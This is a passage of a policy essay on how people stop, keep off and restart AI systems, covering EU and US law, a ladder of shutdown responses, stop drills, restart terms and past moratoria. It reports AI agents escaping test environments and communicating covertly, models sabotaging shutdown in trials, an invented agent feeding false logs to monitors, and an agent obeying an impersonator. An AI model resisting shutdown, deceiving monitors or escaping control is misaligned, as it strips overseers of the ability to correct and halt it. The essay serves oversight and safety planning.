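- **Article 93(1)(c)** lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

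Only the Commission's power is available now. It took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also says that AI agents do not necessarily count as high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to some of them.

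Even after 2028, the Act will not specify which employee in an organisation may stop a system or what evidence should lead them to do so. Article 26 leaves the organisation to judge the risk, although the organisation cannot inspect the model and the supplier wrote the instructions. If the organisation suspends the system, it cannot control whether the same system keeps running elsewhere.

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, had not passed by early October. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop after a serious incident, but not to prevent one. The company would have 48 hours to ask for the order to be reconsidered and would get an answer within five days. The government relied on export controls for the stop in June, and Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

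California is moving towards its own power to order a stop. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Two years later, amid alarm over AI systems escaping their tests, he issued an order that revived parts of the bill, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

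*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which appeared on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are not yet binding. California and New York already have laws on reporting critical safety incidents, but neither law lets the officials who receive a report stop the model.

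### A ladder of responses

People with the legal authority to stop an AI system also need to be able to reach it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six responses to a system that has escaped its operators' control, ending with the costliest and least precise. The first three columns of the table summarize its account, and the last suggests a human failure that could cause each breakdown.

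| Response | Who acts | Why it may not work | Possible human failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using it | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches carefully enough | Inattention, or too much trust in the system's own logs |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about | Nobody kept a list of its access |
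| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control | Managers released or licensed the model without keeping a way to stop it |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Fear of losing a customer, or no emergency contact |
| 5. Force networks to cut it off | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre operators | Officials must reach many companies, and one missed connection is enough to keep it online | Nobody has practised coordinating them |
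| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad | Planners forgot the generators |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new credentials for itself. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot help, because the licence covers what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. The third response was therefore ruled out when the licence was negotiated, long before the emergency.

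The early responses can also fail because the developer is unwilling to act, or because people take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable system could cause several failures at once by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people responsible. Commercial pressure can also cause several failures at once, but the system would be looking for weak points.

Cutting the power is a poor last resort. On-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the electricity fast enough, and that if the companies refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court. Cutting the power would probably not work if an agent could copy itself to other computers faster than people could find it and issue an order.

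Most organisations will never need the last three responses, and they can prepare for the first two with little effort. The hospital group could list every account its agent uses, including those with the pharmacy and the medicine wholesaler, and check the list each month against the wholesaler's records.

### The July 2026 incident

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one company saw the danger and another controlled the system. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The agents in the test found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components, which they were meant to read but not change. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

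Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four days to trace it. Early accounts described a single system that had strayed from its task, and investigators did not correct this until August.

Hugging Face knew about the attack but could act only on its own systems, while OpenAI, which controlled the test, had not connected it with the attack. A company with weaker defences might have spent those four days under attack from agents that OpenAI could have switched off. AI developers could shorten such delays by marking the internet traffic from their tests and publishing an emergency number that someone answers at night. Neither measure would work if the agents removed the marks, but both would help in less extreme cases.

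In September, OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown, but it did not hand over the logs of the incident. Constantin reports that OpenAI eventually aims to have severe problems trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

### Stopping every part of a system

An agent consists of a model and the software that turns the model's output into actions. If a hospital's IT desk stops only the model, the agent's orders already in a wholesaler's queue will still go out. If the desk stops only the software, a scheduled task may restart the software on another server. Perez lists six places where people can halt an agent, from the model and its connections to other services down to the power supply, but halting the agent at any one of them does not undo what it has already done.

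Stopping a system may not make it safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. But the air brakes needed a running engine and the engineer had not applied enough hand brakes, so the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Everyone who attended the fire could see that the engine was off, but someone also needed to ask whether the train would stay in place without it. People who switch off an AI system should likewise ask what depended on it running.

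Stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials of 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the standing instructions, which outrank a user's requests. The tests were artificial and don't show how often models resist shutdown in ordinary use. But they are a good reason to stop an agent by cancelling its passwords and closing its connections, which works regardless of what the model writes.

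Agents can also obey people who have no authority over them. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. People who carry out stops can be deceived in the same way. They need a way to check that an order is genuine, such as calling the decision-maker back on a number they already have, and the agent must not be able to read or alter that exchange.

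### Should a stop be automatic?

An AI system keeps running while staff check an alert. Constantin reports that staff at OpenAI have up to 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false before they have to pause the activity. An agent that takes one action a second could take 1,800 actions in that time.

An automatic pause removes that wait, but it also interrupts harmless work whenever an alert is false. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, h the harm a dangerous system does each minute, T the minutes people need to check an alert, and c the cost of a needless pause. If people reach the right answer in the end either way, pausing first is better when

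p × h × T > (1 − p) × c.

Suppose one alert in ten is real, a dangerous system does 2 units of harm a minute, and staff need 15 minutes to check. Waiting for them then causes an average of 0.1 × 2 × 15 = 3 units of harm per alert. An automatic pause is therefore worthwhile if a needless one does less than about 3.3 units of harm. If staff could check in three minutes, that limit would fall to about 0.7 units.

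Process plants have long used automatic shutdowns. When sensors detect that a measurement has crossed a limit, valves bring the plant to a safe state. In many plants, a loss of power or signal has the same effect. These systems can fail too. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, and a person had to complete the shutdown, so someone on duty must still know how to stop the system by hand.

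In Perez's study, people and institutions made 209 of the 241 stops by withdrawing a product, cutting off a service or issuing an order. The other 32 were automatic cut-offs within the system. Many of the systems had no automatic cut-off, and a successful cut-off may leave no harm to report, so these counts don't show that people are better at stopping AI systems.

With an automatic stop, people still have to choose beforehand which measurements to watch and where to set the limits, and decide afterwards whether to restart. They also have to put up with false alarms. If the hospital's agent stops needlessly three times a week, somebody will want to raise the limit or turn the automatic stop off, just as airlines set their software to ignore approaches that broke only one rule. The hospital group could require the medical director to approve any such change and have someone outside the pharmacy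 review it a month later.

Some researchers propose computer chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their permission to run. If the people responsible forget to renew it or can't agree on whether to, the system stops, whereas with an ordinary off switch it would keep running. But the proposal would achieve little if the person renewing the permission did so without thinking, as many people seem to do when they approve an AI agent's commands.

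Automatic stops are most useful when harm can happen quickly, the limit is easy to measure and a pause causes little disruption. A change to a dose limit without permission meets all three conditions. The hospital's software could block the change, pause the orders it affects and page the pharmacist, while the agent continued its other work. A slow decline in the quality of the agent's orders is harder to measure and leaves more time to think, so people should decide whether to stop the agent in that case.

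### Running a stop drill

A stop drill tests whether people can halt an AI system. It covers everything that has to happen before the system is off, whereas the 72-hour trial of a fallback begins after that.

The hospital should first decide how long a stop may take. Its agent places 1,200 orders a day, or 50 an hour. Suppose pharmacists can intercept 25 wrong orders before any reaches a patient. If every order were wrong, staff would have 30 minutes from the first one to stop the agent. They might allow 15 minutes to notice the problem, 10 to decide and 5 to carry out the stop. If only one order in five were wrong, they would have two and a half hours, but they should practise for the 30-minute case.

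The drill could then run as follows, first on a copy of the agent that cannot place real orders and later on one ward:

1. The organiser chooses an ordinary shift, including some nights, and doesn't tell the staff when the drill will take place. A supervisor who knows about it watches over patients' orders and can end it at any time.
2. The organiser puts a convincing but harmless sign of danger in front of the overseer, such as a false record of a changed dose limit, and starts the clock.
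3. The overseer raises the alarm. The usual decision-maker does not answer, so she has to find the deputy.
4. The deputy decides, and whoever receives the order checks that it is genuine.
5. Staff stop the model, cancel its passwords and deal with the orders still in the queue. They save the logs before anyone reinstalls or deletes anything.
6. Someone else confirms the stop from the pharmacy's and wholesaler's records, without relying on the agent's own logs.
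7. A stranger with a plausible name calls to cancel the stop. Staff should refuse until they have checked with the deputy.
8. The ward starts ordering by hand, and someone tells the overseer what became of her alarm.

The organiser should write down what counts as failure beforehand, so that nobody can excuse a bad result afterwards. The drill fails if any of these things happens:

- The overseer misses the sign, or sees it and doesn't report it.
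- She cannot reach anyone entitled to decide.
- The deputy has evidence that meets the agreed trigger but lets the agent run.
- The agent places even one order after staff have declared it off.
- Only one engineer knows how to carry out the stop, or the stop requires the agent's help.
- Staff obey the stranger.
- The logs have gaps, or an urgent order gets lost in the change to manual work.
- Everything works, but it takes 40 minutes.

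Stopping the agent because of a planted sign counts as a success, even though there was no real danger. If the staff guessed the date of the drill beforehand, the organiser should disregard a pass but still count a failure. After a failure, the hospital should fix the cause and repeat the whole drill, because a team that practises only the step it got wrong may still take ten minutes to find the deputy.

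## Keeping a system off and deciding when to restart it

A successful stop drill ends with the hospital group's agent off and the ward ordering by hand. In the original incident, the group reached that point within a minute of the medical director's order, and the agent was running again less than three days later.

People usually stop a system while they can see the danger, but to keep it off they have to make the same decision again every day, with fewer and fewer reminders of the reason. When a hospital switches off an agent that was changing dose limits, staff see no new evidence against it, but they do see medicines reach the wards late every morning. A company that has halted a model can also see its rivals carry on. One person may be enough to stop a system, but it stays off only if everyone with the power to restart it leaves it alone.

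### How the chance of reversal adds up

Suppose k parties can each restart a system, and each has the same chance, r, of doing so in any one week. If they act independently, the chance that the stop lasts n weeks is (1 − r)^(k × n).

| | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party, 5% a week | 81% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| One party, 1% a week | 96% | 88% | 77% | 59% |
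| Ten parties, 1% a week each | 67% | 27% | 7% | 0.5% |

A manager who resists pressure to restart a system in 19 weeks out of 20 would seem firm to most colleagues, but she has only a 26% chance of keeping it off for half a year. If her chance of giving in were 1% a week, she would have a 77% chance of keeping it off that long. If ten managers could each restart the system, and each had a 1% chance of giving in each week, the chance of it staying off for half a year would be about 7%.

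The weekly chance that a party restarts the system probably doesn't stay the same. If it starts at 1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a week as the backlog grows, a single party keeps the system off for 26 weeks only 39% of the time. The ten parties may not be independent either. If the same bad quarter would make them all restart at once, they behave more like one party, and with a constant 1% weekly chance, the probability that all ten keep the system off for 26 weeks is closer to 77%. Rivals are less likely to restart together at first, but a restart by one gives the others a reason to follow.

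Some restarts are accidents. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay back online in March 2016 while testing it, as Second Thoughts recounts, and a hospital's IT desk could accidentally restart a system by restoring a server from last week's backup. An organisation can therefore make a stop last longer by reducing the number of people and programs that can end it. If each has a 1% chance of restarting the system in any given week, cutting their number from ten to two raises the chance that the stop lasts 26 weeks from 7% to 59%.

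### Recent stops and how they ended

The table compares six episodes. Sam Altman's dismissal is only an analogy, because OpenAI's board removed a person and not an AI system.

| Episode | Who stopped what, and why | Who wanted a restart | Evidence required | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, whom it no longer trusted | Employees, investors and Microsoft | None | Altman returned within five days |
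| Anthropic-Pentagon dispute, from February 2026 | Anthropic refused some military uses, and the president banned its products | Nobody had halted the military's use of AI | None | Work moved to other suppliers |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government cut off foreign nationals after learning of a way round the safeguards | Anthropic | No published test | Staged return by 1 July |
| OpenAI's first pause, announced in August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | More secure environments, checked one workload at a time | Much of the work resumed, and another agent escaped in September |
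| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI halted its most capable models after that escape | OpenAI | A validated fix and further adversarial testing | Training resumed without internet access |
| Anthropic's training delay, announced on 30 November 2026 | Anthropic postponed its next model to improve security and alignment | Anthropic, which plans to train the model | A higher standard of both | Due to last until January at least |

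OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had acted quickly and in secret, without winning over the people whose support it would need afterwards. An outside law firm investigated the dismissal but did not finish until March 2024, more than three months after Altman's return. Its findings could have informed the decision to reinstate him only if someone had been able to delay that decision until then.

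The pressure to restart Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began on the first day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, without details of the security concern. Anthropic complied, called the order a misunderstanding and started working to restore access. It believed the government was worried about a single method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

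The order is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell what the government required before a restart. On 26 June it allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back online worldwide the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). By then, Perez reports, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the method the government had seen.

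The government lost little by waiting, which made it a more detached judge than Anthropic, and it let the models return in stages. But the new classifier dealt with only one known method of getting around the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that all the industry's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow methods, and that somebody will probably find broad ones eventually. The classifier was a good reason to restart if the government feared only the method it had seen, but if it feared misuse of the model in general, it needed tests of many other methods.

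OpenAI's first pause had clearer terms. The company suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and widened its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a gradual restart in which OpenAI assessed individual workloads before letting them resume and left many paused until it could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI kept the largest planned run on hold until there was more evidence of alignment.

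This was careful compared with the other cases, but not careful enough. On 20 September another model reached the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the improvements made after the July attack were insufficient. Checking that engineers have repaired the known weaknesses reveals little about those nobody has found.

BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the second pause, OpenAI looked for unknown weaknesses by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on 1 October. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. A search like this is better evidence for a restart than a list of completed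 repairs, although agents can miss weaknesses too.

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and judged the results itself. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not object beforehand. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

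Anthropic's training delay is different because the model did not exist yet, so no customer lost anything. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the delay would last "at least six weeks" and that no incident had prompted it. A minimum length gives some protection against starting early out of impatience, but reaching it is a poor reason to start, because security doesn't improve merely with time.

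These cases are too few and too different to show which terms make a stop last. OpenAI and Anthropic also chose the length of their own pauses, and 11 days or six weeks is a mild test of anyone's ability to resist restarting.

### Did three shutdowns fail in the Pentagon dispute?

In February 2026 the US military wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude without the company's prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the military began to replace them. *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety* counts the refusal, Trump's ban and the military's transition order as three shutdown mechanisms and concludes that none of them worked. Kim writes that the system "changed providers, changed networks, and continued operating".

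A shutdown fails if somebody tries to halt a system and it keeps running, or if it comes back on without good reason. By that test, none of the three was a failed shutdown:

- **The refusal** limited what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying it for other work.
- **The ban** was aimed at a supplier. It succeeded to the extent that agencies stopped using Anthropic's products, whatever they used instead.
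- **The transition order** was meant to keep the work going with other products, so continued operation was its purpose.

Kim's reading makes sense only if "the system" means the military's use of AI in general. Nobody with authority over that use had tried to stop it, so nobody had to resist restarting it. The dispute therefore can't show whether long use of AI weakens people's ability to keep it off.

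The case does show that a supplier has little power to stop a use when others will take the work. Suppose five companies could each provide a dangerous service, and each has an 80% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all five refuse only 33% of the time. The customer in this case could also punish a refusal, which may make the next company less likely to refuse. To stop a use they consider dangerous, people need a rule that binds the user or an agreement that covers every capable supplier.

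### Longer precedents

Scientists and governments have kept other dangerous work on hold for much longer than any AI company has.

| Moratorium | Who stopped | Terms for ending it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists, voluntarily | A better understanding of the hazards, or ways to contain them | A conference let most work resume with precautions |
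| Gain-of-function funding, October 2014 to December 2017 | The US government | A risk assessment and a new policy | Funding resumed under a review procedure |
| Nuclear tests, November 1958 to September 1961 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Progress towards a treaty with inspections | The Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might acquire toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly when the question would be reconsidered. Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar,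 California, and agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, while the most dangerous should still wait.

Several conditions made this moratorium easier to keep. It lasted seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments that relatively few laboratories could do. Most of those laboratories relied on public grants and on the good opinion of other scientists. No hospital or business depended on the results, so the moratorium did little harm beyond delaying research.

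On 17 October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It planned to end the pause once it had formally assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy on such research. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten of them continue as exceptions. The NIH lifted the pause after more than three years, on 19 December 2017, when its parent department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals before funding them.

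The government could maintain this pause because it controlled public funding, but it could only ask privately funded researchers to join. The exceptions made the pause less complete but may also have helped it last, since researchers with an urgent public health reason could request one instead of campaigning to end the pause.

Rivalry was much fiercer in the nuclear case. The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October 1958, when treaty talks began, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend tests for a year at a time, depending on progress towards inspections. At the end of 1959 he let the formal commitment lapse and promised only to announce any new tests in advance. The talks continued slowly, and France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961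 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests, and the United States resumed two weeks later.

The three powers had refrained from nuclear testing for almost 148 weeks, which is remarkable for armed rivals without an inspection system. One reversal among three parties in that time is a rate of about 0.2% per party per week, although a single case is hardly enough for an estimate. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. He also said that a free society can't keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place. If he was right, a country that honours a moratorium gradually becomes less able to respond when a rival breaks it. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

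All three were moratoria on research and testing, so they are better evidence about pauses in AI training than about withdrawing a product that people use every day. They are also among the best-known examples, and may make moratoria look more durable than they usually are, because those that collapse quickly tend to be forgotten.

### Writing the restart terms first

Perez found that none of forty laws, standards and policies on AI gives complete rules for when a stopped system may run again. The people who stop a system can write those rules themselves, preferably before they need them, because once the system is off, everyone can work out which terms would suit them.

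Time alone should not be one of the terms for restarting. Suppose the hospital group's vendor says the fault was a one-off, but there is a 10% chance of a lasting fault that would cost 100. Keeping the agent off costs 2 a week, and a week's investigation has a 60% chance of finding and fixing a lasting fault if there is one. The first week of investigation therefore saves an expected 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6, more than the 2 it costs. If the investigators find nothing, the chance of a lasting fault falls to about 4.3%, and a second week saves about 2.6. If they still find nothing, the chance falls to 1.7% and a third week would save only about 1, so the group should restart the agent.

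So even a cautious organisation should stop waiting at some point. But the weeks of waiting are worthwhile only because somebody is investigating. A week spent waiting for complaints to die down brings the same loss of 2 without reducing the danger.

A restart test must also run long enough to catch the fault. The agent changed the dose limits again 11 days after the chief operating officer turned it back on. If a fault like that appears once every 11 days on average, a three-day trial would reveal it only 24% of the time. The group would need to run the trial for 33 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A copy of the agent could work through 33 days of old orders in a few hours, but this might miss a fault that depends on live data from the wholesaler.

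For a frontier model, the equivalent would be a written argument that further training is safe, with evidence for each step. OpenAI has called for such documentation but concedes that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. An AI company may therefore be unable to write a complete restart test in advance, but it can at least decide who will run the tests and which results would rule out a restart.

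### Who decides, and how the system comes back

The person who loses most while a system is off should not decide when to restart it. At the hospital group, the chief operating officer had a quarterly target and could restart the agent alone. The group could let one person stop the agent but require two to restart it. If each of the two has a 5% chance of giving in each week, and they decide independently, the chance that both give in that week is 0.25%, and the stop has a 94% chance of lasting 26 weeks. If the same pressure affects them both, the second signature adds almost nothing, and the chance falls towards 26%, the figure for one person deciding alone. The second person should therefore come from outside the department that wants the agent back, or from outside the organisation.

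An outsider may know less about the system and may be too cautious, since she loses nothing by waiting. If she has to give written reasons for a refusal, the organisation can respond to them. For an AI company, the outsider could be an evaluator who must agree before the company resumes. METR and Redwood had no such role in OpenAI's October restart.

Restarting a system in stages limits the damage if the decision to restart is wrong. The US government and Anthropic staged the return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by user. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for a small group. OpenAI staged its August restart by workload. Each stage needs stated limits, a particular result to look for, and a result that would end it. The chief operating officer called her restart "a limited trial", but it had none of these.

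A fixed review date can protect a stop from daily argument. If managers may reopen the question every week, with a 5% chance of reversal each time, the stop has a 26% chance of lasting half a year. If they may reopen it only in weeks 13 and 26, with a 10% chance of reversal each time, the chance rises to 81%. The promise not to reopen the question early has to be credible, but it should allow an exception for new evidence. A review date also reassures people who fear that a temporary stop will become permanent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted in August that OpenAI had not said when its largest run would resume. That is safer than promising a date when restarting might not be justified, but it leaves people unsure when OpenAI will next review the decision.

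Reviews can happen earlier or later than planned. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in work on more transmissible bird flu, and the pause lasted a year. The organisation therefore has to decide what happens if nobody holds the review or the reviewers can't agree. A system with a known dangerous fault should stay off in either case.

The hospital group could put all of this on one page:

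1. The vendor has explained why the agent changed the dose limits and can make a copy do it again.
2. After the repair, the copy gets through 33 days of orders without changing a limit, and a pharmacist from another hospital tries to provoke it.
3. The medical director and that pharmacist both agree to the restart in writing. The chief operating officer may argue her case to them.
4. The agent returns on one ward, for supplies such as bandages, then for low-risk medicines, and for opioids last. Any unauthorised change switches it off again.
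5. The group reviews the stop every second Friday. If it misses a review, the agent stays off.
6. If the vendor has found no cause after six weeks, the group decides whether to replace the agent.

The last item prevents a stop from becoming an endless investigation. It also gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

### Agreement among rivals

An AI company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to companies that don't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants companies to slow down but considers a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. When Anthropic announced its delay, it described six weeks as very substantial, given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

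A simple calculation shows when a pause by one company could backfire. Suppose a careful developer has a 70% chance of being the first to build a dangerous kind of system, and a careless rival has a 30% chance. The chance of disaster is 2% if the careful developer is first and 10% if the rival is.

| | Careful developer is first | Disaster if careful developer is first | Disaster if rival is first | Overall chance of disaster |
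|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 70% | 2% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Careful developer pauses briefly | 65% | 1% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Careful developer pauses for longer | 55% | 1% | 10% | 5.1% |
| Both pause | 70% | 1% | 5% | 2.2% |

With these invented numbers, the careful developer makes the world safer by pausing alone only if the pause lowers its chance of being first by less than about eight percentage points. A joint pause does far more good, because it also makes the rival safer. But any developer can use the argument against pausing alone, and each is likely to see itself as the careful one. The argument also does not support running a system that is already causing harm.

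Some rivals have publicly supported joint action. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international ability to deliberately slow development. When Amodei proposed coordinated checkpoints in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, as Perez recounts. At an OpenAI staff meeting shortly before, Altman had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, although Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, warned that agreement might be difficult. None of this commits a company to stay paused if it wants to resume.

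Competition law is an obstacle because companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. TechSpot reported in September that Altman's support for a slowdown had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Verification is also an obstacle because a company might continue a training run in secret, whereas the nuclear powers could detect most large explosions from a distance. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by companies with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. Governments could also give companies legal permission to coordinate on safety, but would have to keep it narrow.

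### The case against long stops

Stopping a system ends whatever good it was doing. The June order cut off cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers from Mythos 5, which they were using to find weaknesses in their own systems, while attackers with other tools did not have to pause. Amodei expects AI to speed up medical research, and if he is right, a long halt in development would lead to deaths as well as financial losses. The patients who died would be as hard to identify as the people a stop saves.

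Long stops can also interrupt safety research. OpenAI's first pause affected safety and alignment work, so the company gave that work priority in the move to more secure environments. Researchers who want to know why a model misbehaved may have to run it. A hold should therefore allow investigation under strict isolation, just as the gain-of-function pause allowed exceptions. Someone outside the project should decide what counts as investigation.

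The size of these losses depends on how much good people expect from AI and how dangerous they think it is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who doubts that will accept a much longer stop. Amodei himself writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he and his critics disagree partly about the evidence, not only about whether stopping is ever right.

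People can also misuse the power to stop AI systems. A government could switch off a company's model to punish it for a political dispute, to favour a competitor or to silence a service its critics use. Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, but objected to an order that gave no specific reason. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic stood to gain from that argument, but an unexplained order is a problem even if it is justified, because outsiders can't tell it from an abusive one and the company can't know what to fix.

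Rivals could also misuse a joint pause by agreeing to one when it suits the leaders and keeps newcomers out. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared safety standards but also defends competition as a protection against concentrated power. Putting one body in charge of every restart would create some of the concentration that OpenAI warns about.

These objections are strongest against long, general halts in AI development and much weaker against keeping one system off for a few weeks while somebody finds out why it was changing drug doses. As a stop gets longer or wider, the officials who order it should have to give more evidence and accept more frequent review. They should publish their reasons, giving secret details to a court or an independent panel, and the order should expire unless they can justify it again. A dangerous system may come back on if they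 miss the deadline, so a judge should be able to extend the order for a few days while they make their case.

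## Measuring and studying the human conditions

The hospital group can write down who may stop its ordering agent, how staff will manage without it and what must happen before it goes back into use. An inspector who reads those documents still won't know whether people would follow them. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), by Langer, Lazar and Baum, discusses ways of checking, from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. Finding out whether the medical director's deputy answers the phone, for example, requires a test, because a checklist can confirm only that there is a deputy.

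### Five measurements

Each of the five tasks has a measurement that an organisation can take without special equipment.

| Task | Measurement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | Share of planted errors that overseers catch | Dangers that nobody thought to plant |
| Decide to stop | Time from trigger to order | Whether the order was right, and dangers that no trigger covers |
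| Carry out the stop | Time from order to confirmed halt | Harm already under way, such as orders in a wholesaler's queue |
| Keep the system off | Hours of work sustained on the fallback | Whether managers would resist pressure to restart |
| Restart only for good reasons | Time until someone reverses the stop | Whether the reasons were good |

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that someone who rejected everything would appear to have perfect detection. The organisation also has to decide what counts as catching an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own rating in only 21% of the cases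 with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they revised when the AI system was right. The organisation should count only the errors an overseer acts on, because noticing an error doesn't by itself prevent harm.

How quickly people find errors and how confident they feel are poor substitutes for measuring the share of errors they catch. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new interface for checking an agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

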